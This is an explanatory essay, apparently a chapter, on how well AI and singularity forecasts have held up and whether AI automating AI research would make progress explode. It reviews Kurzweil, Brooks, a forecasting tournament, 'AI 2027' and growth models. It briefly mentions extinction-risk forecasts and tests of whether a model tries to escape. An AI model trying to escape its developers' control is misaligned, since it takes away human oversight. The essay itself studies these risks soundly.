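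A warning that prevents a disaster also looks just like a false alarm afterwards. Jonas thought it would be unjust to mock the alarmists when things turned out well. Sometimes they deserve it, but the good outcome alone can't show whether they do. Programmers could check warnings about the millennium bug by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing what failed. Warnings about AI need similar evidence beforehand, such as tests of whether a model tries to escape.

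*Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* (Dinneen, 2014) discusses passages in which Jonas considers whether an ecological crisis might require a well-meaning tyranny, or mass deception of the kind Plato called a noble lie. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing while they still have a choice. Even on that reading, frightening people this way is risky, because a public that catches experts exaggerating one danger has less reason to believe them about the next.

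### When inaction is also dangerous

Jonas's rule forbids too much when people apply it to ordinary hazards. Germany shut eight of its seventeen nuclear reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because power stations burned more fossil fuel. Fear of a nuclear accident had drawn attention away from the less dramatic harm of air pollution.

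Jonas meant the rule mainly for gambles with the existence or essential nature of humanity, and a reactor accident would threaten neither. He also made an exception that allowed people to stake everything to avert the greatest evil, but never merely to improve a life that is already bearable. He could therefore reject risking extinction to gain much longer lives, even though people would die during the delay, because humanity can continue without the cure.

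The exception is harder to apply when both choices might end in catastrophe. Advanced AI might destroy humanity, but it might also be needed to stop an engineered pandemic that would do the same. A worldwide ban on it might prevent the first disaster but lead to permanent tyranny, which would threaten the human freedom that Jonas also wanted to protect. Each option then has a prognosis grave enough to forbid it, and the only way to choose is to estimate which disaster is more likely.

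## How accurate singularity forecasts have been

Nobody can check a forecast for 2045 yet, but most people who predict a singularity have also made predictions for nearer dates, many of which have passed. Kurzweil has made more of these predictions than anyone else. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years in enough detail for others to judge whether he was right.

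### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil graded his own predictions first. He rated 115 of the 147 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, meaning he was off by only a year or two, for a combined 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, was not satisfied with the ratings he found online and organized his own. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. His nine assessors rated 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated 30% as true and 57% as false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

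The predictions for 2019 were much less accurate. This time Armstrong had 34 volunteers assess 105 statements, which produced 3,078 judgements. About half of the judgements were "false", another 15% were "weakly false", and only about a quarter were true to any degree. The assessors agreed unanimously on just five statements, all of which they judged false. Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did especially badly.

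A commenter on Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did far better on software. Kurzweil expected nanotube chips to replace silicon by 2019, but they had not. He also expected good speech recognition, translation apps that people could use in conversation, and wide use of large neural networks. All had arrived by then, many only a few years earlier, and few experts in 1999 would have predicted them from the methods of the time.

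Life expectancy is the clearest biological miss. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years. Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, found that the real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from reducing early deaths. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for adding more than a year annually from 2011 to 2029, and as of 2026 he gives about 2032.

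Given this record, his date for human-level AI, which is mostly a forecast about software, is more credible than his picture of 2045. People cannot connect their brains to AI by then unless biology and hardware advance as fast as software.

### Why the scores differ so much

Kurzweil's score depends heavily on how the grader divides his forecasts into separate predictions. He predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one assessor marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil thus got half marks, although only the prediction about intelligent roads had been in doubt. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score. If three statements depend on a fourth that proves false, a strict grader records four misses, while Kurzweil might record one.

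Vague wording can also let forecasters get credit without foreseeing anything. One prediction for 2019 was that people would have "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own pattern of connections. Many assessors could not decide whether this was true, and a commenter objected that scientists had known it long before 1999.

Scores also depend on how much error in timing the grader allows. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. Both predictions were false that year and arguably true in 2020. A grader who allows an error of a year or two, as Kurzweil did, would give him credit for changes the pandemic caused. Most of his predictions also stay true once fulfilled, so his score should rise over time even if his dates were badly wrong.

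No grader had a baseline showing what score an ordinary well-informed person would have reached in 1999, so nobody can say whether 42% is good. Armstrong thought it was far better than chance because many of the statements were quite specific, but he had no way to calculate what score chance would give.

Luu's results show that a percentage alone is a poor measure of forecasting skill. He regraded the list of Kurzweil's predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% figure, and got 7%. The other futurists he could score did about as badly, with 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, but mostly by making very cautious predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones, so his score does not mean he is fourteen times better at forecasting than Kurzweil.

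Luu thought the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. The better predictors, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and Microsoft's early leaders, knew their field in detail and tended to learn from their mistakes. But Luu chose them from memory and acknowledged the bias this brings. He may have remembered them because they were right.

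### A sceptic's scorecard

Since January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a public record of his predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He has promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Many readers thought the predictions were gloomy when he made them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well and that he had been a little too optimistic.

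The latest edition, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (summer 2026), settles seven more predictions early. He had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were below 8.5%. He had also said driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in a year to prove him wrong. His prediction that tourist flights to the edge of space would leave more than once a week by 2026 was too optimistic, because one of the two companies offering them paused its flights to work on a Moon lander.

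Brooks's method favours him because a "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct even if the event happens decades later or never. He acknowledges this about his dates for people on Mars, which he now thinks are wildly optimistic but expects to mark "not wrong". He also decides what counts as the event happening. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi in a major American city would take passengers between points of their choice before 2032. Waymo appears to do this already, but Brooks doesn't count it because people in a control centre can give the cars instructions when they get stuck. His reason is fair, but an outside grader might well have marked the prediction wrong.

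Brooks's largest misses came from underestimating progress. He did not foresee that SpaceX would raise the total number of Falcon 9 launches from 46 to 582 in eight years. In AI, he predicted that the next big thing would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and language models took off in 2023. Brooks says he was lucky with the date and admits he had no idea what the big thing would be.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

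Kurzweil and Brooks are individuals with strong views, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of forecasting politics and world events. The participants debated in teams and tried to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

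Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. Four of them were about AI performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
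| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four results are weaker evidence than they seem, because one general improvement in language models raised all four scores.

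Outside AI, both groups often overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

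The tournament's organizers had hoped to use accuracy on the short-run questions to judge whose view of extinction to trust, but they found no meaningful correlation between the two. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the least accurate ones, so the large gap between the experts and the superforecasters remains unexplained.

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after 2022. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several sets of forecasts with eighteen months of results. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Claude helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd, who had argued that human-level AI might arrive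 by 2030, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He found that AI company leaders were the main group to predict faster progress than occurred, and they were only slightly off. Someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

Todd's title is a little too sweeping. Forecasters in a 2025 survey expected the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, to reach 88% by the end of that year. It reached 81%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The errors fit Kurzweil's pattern fairly well. People have mostly underestimated what AI programs can do, and have often overestimated how soon other technologies will be cheap, safe or widely used.

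### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario for an intelligence explosion in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, has an AI that takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, using trends, war games and comments from experts, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for the intelligence explosion (their mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later.

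Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote a scenario in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander is not a neutral judge, but the scenario impressed OpenAI enough that it hired Kokotajlo.

A mathematical model accompanied the new story. One version of it relied on time horizons, which measure an AI system by how long its tasks would take a person. In early 2025 the best systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the model assumed that this length would double in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and about the same to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The times then add up as follows:

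4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Like a hyperbolic curve, the time horizon therefore becomes infinite on a definite date, around the end of 2028.

A computational physicist who examined the code objected that the date of this infinity does not depend on how capable AI is at the start. When someone changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still 2026, and its median was 2035. A model that responds so weakly to its starting data is poor evidence for any date. The 10% figure was also a guess, and the original model gave it no range of uncertainty.

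The forecasters replied that long tasks need few extra skills, so someone who can manage a week-long project can nearly manage a year-long one. The physicist doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of year-long projects. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticism and revised the model. The flaw weakens the argument for 2027, but the scenario could still come true.

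Kokotajlo and colleagues made many claims that others can check, and they have graded those claims themselves. The results below come mainly from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Todd made the revenue comparison for September 2026.

| Claim in the scenario | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
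| Best score on SWE-bench Verified is 85% | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The best Chinese models are about 6 months behind | Mid-2026 | About 4 months |
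| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | About $65 billion |

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable claims was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. As with Kurzweil, the result depended on the method of counting. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead. In August they put the speed at 70% to 90%. They also listed their clear misses, including the section on China, the level of security at AI companies, and how much the public would care about AI. Their self-assessment is far more candid than Kurzweil's, and the scenario's record is good for such a detailed story, though about half of the period it covers was still to come.

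Their own dates have moved a good deal. During 2025 they came to expect slower progress than they had at first. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Forecasters at the company FutureSearch (2026), who had studied the original model and predicted slower progress, wrote that the scenario had seemed far-fetched to them but that many of its details now looked "scarily close" to reality. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a date that moves later and then earlier within eighteen months needs wide error bars.

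The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR, an organization that tests AI systems, published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was making progress. METR put the pace at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now all expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

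Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate behind this revision. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Other evidence suggests that the scenario overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks were more than 100 times longer than those the companies' systems could manage. Real research is messier than tests, which use tidy problems with clear answers. A system that fails at long projects can still speed up research by doing thousands of short tasks, so the two findings are compatible.

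### What a good record shows about a break in the trend

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to keep improving along its present curve, and another expects the same curve until 2029 and then explosive improvement. Their predictions are identical for every year before 2029, so no result from those years can favour either of them. Most of Kurzweil's hits and misses likewise fail to distinguish between these two views. Whether translation apps arrived on time is useful evidence about his sense of timing, but not about what happens once machines do the research.

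Kurzweil's record is a reason to put less weight on his more distant dates. Armstrong's volunteers judged 42% of his ten-year predictions to be at least partly true, but only about a quarter of his twenty-year predictions. His 2005 forecast put the singularity forty years away, twice as far ahead as the longest of these predictions.

Short-run results are evidence about a predicted break only if the theory behind it also predicts something unusual beforehand. "AI 2027" does, since it predicts that AI will already be speeding up AI research before the explosion begins. If METR's estimate is right, it is better evidence for an explosion than anything in Kurzweil's record, but it supports only part of the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that AI could become superhuman at AI research and then be held back elsewhere, for example by a lack of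 data from other fields. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more willing to draw conclusions. He thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

A fair scoring rule would start with a probability, a date and an agreed test of what counts as success, and leave the grading to other people. The Brier score then measures the error:

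score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast scored 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scored 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

The grader should also score a simple extension of the trend and give credit only to predictions that beat it. Safe predictions, such as Kurzweil's about conventional roads, would then earn almost nothing. Predictions that would all come true or all fail together should count as one. Brooks would have to replace "no earlier than 2027" with a probability for each year, and would lose marks if the event came in 2040 and he had expected it much sooner.

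Forecasts of a sharp break from past trends should be judged mainly on questions where the rival views disagree. One such question in the tournament, which closes in 2030, asked whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, they will score 0.98 and 0.83 (lower is better), while someone who had said 90% would score 0.01. If he has not, both groups will score almost zero and the person who said 90% would score 0.81.

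## Whether AI that improves AI would make progress explode

Forecasts of a sharp break from past trends, such as "AI 2027", depend on a feedback loop in which better AI takes over more of the research that produces the next AI. Economists have studied similar loops for decades, because a growing economy pays for the research that makes it grow. Their equations give the conditions under which such a loop speeds up or fades, and researchers have begun to fit them to data from the AI industry.

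### A workforce that enlarges itself

Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code in an AI system. A company can use a better algorithm in its own research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of design and factory construction. The fastest version of the loop would therefore run on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

That stock could run enough AI to do the work of millions of researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million would be far more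 than the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models.

If these AI researchers made the software twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many of them. Progress would then speed up if the extra researchers more than offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

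### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, it is

growth rate of software = E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and when it is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

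While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of software = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the software keeps improving but ever more slowly.

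Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.5, which makes β about 0.67. After the software doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 1.59 times as many researchers, because the easier ideas are gone. But the doubling also provides twice as many researchers, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.7 instead, keeping the same rate takes 2.69 times as many researchers, so growth slows even though their number has doubled.

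The table assumes that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes four months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2nd doubling | 5.4 months | 4 months | 3.2 months |
| 5th doubling | 13 months | 4 months | 1.6 months |
| 10th doubling | 58 months | 4 months | 0.5 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 18 years | 3.3 years | 17 months |

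With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. With r at 1.5, each takes about 0.79 times as long, and the whole infinite series adds up to

4 ÷ (1 − 0.79) ≈ 19 months

at which point the software would be infinitely good.

The infinity is an artefact of the model's assumptions that r never changes and that any number of researchers can work at once. Real software approaches the limit of what its chips can do, so r must eventually fall below 1. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available. And economists have tested equations like this one mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, which gives little reason to trust them when software doubles every two weeks. The model is more useful for showing whether, and how quickly, progress starts to speed up in the first few doublings.

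### Estimates of r

When software and research labour both grow at steady rates, r equals software's growth rate divided by labour's. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data, before AI has taken over any research.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity had fallen in fields from computer chips to farming and drug development. Thorstad cites this as a reason to expect a slowdown, but it shows only that β is above zero, and r can still be above 1. Between 1971 and 2014, the research behind Moore's law grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. Chips were an unusually favourable case, and the research figure counts spending on equipment as well as labour. For the American economy as a whole, the paper's findings imply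 an r of only about a third.

The main estimates for AI come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Its central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and values above 1 would mean acceleration. But the 90% ranges run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third rules out a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who published papers in each area, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. They warn that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realize.

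Chan and colleagues average the central values and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks. The 17 months are counted from when AI does all the research, and the estimate assumes that r stays at its historical level throughout.

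A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) follows the usual assumption that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The forecast is therefore not very sensitive to λ, but it fails if r is below 1.

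There is good reason to think r might be lower than these estimates, which come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly. Some software advances, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, work much better on large training runs. Some of the apparent progress in software may therefore have needed more chips, and the loop might be weaker if the number of chips stayed fixed.

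Other omissions could mean that r is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to more researchers, although an exceptional researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

### Diminishing returns in a very large workforce

The equation allows for diminishing returns, but it assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same proportion, even with millions of researchers already. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers joined it, because they would still have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds.

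Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that research also depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing work among researchers and combining the results. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual forecast is unchanged. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly than both, automation might raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

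AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies need no training and can share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model also have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody has measured how fast the tools for coordinating these AIs improve, so the historical estimates of r cannot by themselves show that progress would explode.

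### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of the models it released. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold and the supply of chips stayed the same, most of them might have to wait to run anything.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, the same measure that Nordhaus used for the whole economy. Above one, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. Below one, the chips set a limit. If labour and computing power start out equally important and s is the elasticity, unlimited labour can speed up progress by at most

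2^(s ÷ (1 − s))

At an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum speed-up is twofold. At 0.83 it is 32-fold, close to the 30-fold limit in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, and at 0.91 it is about a thousandfold. A modest error in the elasticity can therefore change the forecast from a mild speed-up to an enormous one.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. When they counted total computing power, they found that labour could replace it fairly easily. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they found that labour could not replace it, and in that case software alone could not cause an explosion. They later co-wrote a paper that calls the findings inconclusive.

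The larger question is whether researchers can learn from small experiments what works in large models. They can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also tend to need the most computing power to discover and test. That favours the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two results, although AI might find better ways to extrapolate.

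### Tasks that resist automation

By Thorstad's bottleneck argument, AI can speed up research at most tenfold if people do a tenth of the work, and at most a hundredfold if they do a hundredth. Progress can therefore keep accelerating while people still do some of the work, as long as their share keeps shrinking quickly.

In July 2026, Tom Davidson and three economists made a related argument in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* They found that automating both hardware and software research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain unautomated. Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together. For example, better software helps to design better chips, and better chips run more of the AI that improves the software. Combining the loops makes an explosion easier to achieve but slower, because chips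 take time to build.

Their result gives conditions for an explosion, but there is little evidence on whether the real world meets them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones shows that the effect depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Nobody knows which tasks will be the last to be automated. A common guess is generating ideas and choosing between them, which researchers call taste. Anthropic has compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Models released in 2025 did better than the person half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

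Rapid improvement could also be limited to tasks where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all tasks. There is already some sign of it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that scores on its AI capabilities index have grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found a speed-up on three measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

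The speed-up in early 2024 is poor evidence for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. AI did little AI research at the time, and the speed-up roughly coincided with new training methods that reward models for correct answers.

### Training runs and other slow steps

The largest training runs can take three months or more. In the r = 1.5 column of the table, the third doubling of the software already takes less than three months. But one training run could deliver several doublings, and companies can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Slow training runs therefore need not stop rapid progress, but calculations of its speed have to account for them.

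Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, treats progress as a series of rounds in which each system helps to build the next. The length of a round is its generation time. If every round takes at least a week, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round improves the software by a finite amount, so it cannot become infinitely good by that date, however large the improvements are.

A true mathematical singularity requires rounds of improvement to shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described such a case in 1985. If AI kept Moore's law going and each doubling of computer speed halved the time needed for the next, the doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Ord thinks the time per round is very unlikely to approach zero in practice, because each way of improving AI seems to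 take some minimum amount of time.

Growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, its growth rate would keep rising, but its capability would be finite on every date. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI made each round of improvement shorter, continue as a very fast exponential once the rounds could not get any shorter, and then level off. The middle of that process could be as disruptive to people living through it as hyperbolic growth.

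Ord also warns that an infinite score can mean less than it seems to. A system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, and METR's time horizon, the measure behind one version of the "AI 2027" model, behaves in much the same way. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

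### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, before AI does all the research. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress in AI that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Their estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and follows a small improvement around the loop:

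1. Software that is 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.
2. If each point makes research 15% more productive, 0.065 points makes it about 1% more productive.
3. If r is 1, that extra research eventually makes the software another 1% more efficient.

The loop sustains itself if each improvement in AI leads to another at least as large, so the threshold is a 15% increase in research productivity per one-point gain in score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

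Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity rises by about 9% for each point a model gains. In a survey, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude model had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit, and sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply productivity by about four. At that rate, a 1% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, so the acceleration fades.

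Different assumptions could move the result in either direction. Fourfold is probably too high, and if the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, each point was worth only about 4%. But the threshold depends on r, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year. One recent estimate they cite puts the growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they estimated.

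The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the benefit from each new model has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, but not by a reassuring margin.

METR later estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. This suggests that the feedback loop has strengthened, but the doubling could be a one-time increase. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if the pace kept rising without more people or chips.

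### Figures from inside the AI companies

Anthropic acknowledges that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the best evidence comes from AI companies. The table combines figures from Cunningham and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
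| Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as many, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Working time of AI agents for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organization | Less than a day, before June 2026 | 3.1 days, mid-August 2026 |

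In the six months to July 2026, the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run coding models for its own staff grew a hundredfold. By August, the typical OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top 10% by usage used more than $7,000 worth. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because so few people came.

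These figures leave little doubt that AI now does a large part of the work, but they don't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. The 3.1-day figure measures how long agents ran, including any time they spent on failed attempts.

OpenAI's data also show that the agents still need people. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours required someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated research "intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

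Counts of code are especially hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if the other work is a strict bottleneck. If an engineer spends half the day writing code and the other half deciding what to write and checking the results, even instant coding can only double the output, provided each piece of code needs as much thought as before. An eightfold rise therefore means that less human work goes into each line. AI may have taken over some of the thinking, or people may now write code that was previously not worth the effort. The first change would speed up research much more than the second.

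METR's 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the survey was poorly worded, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.

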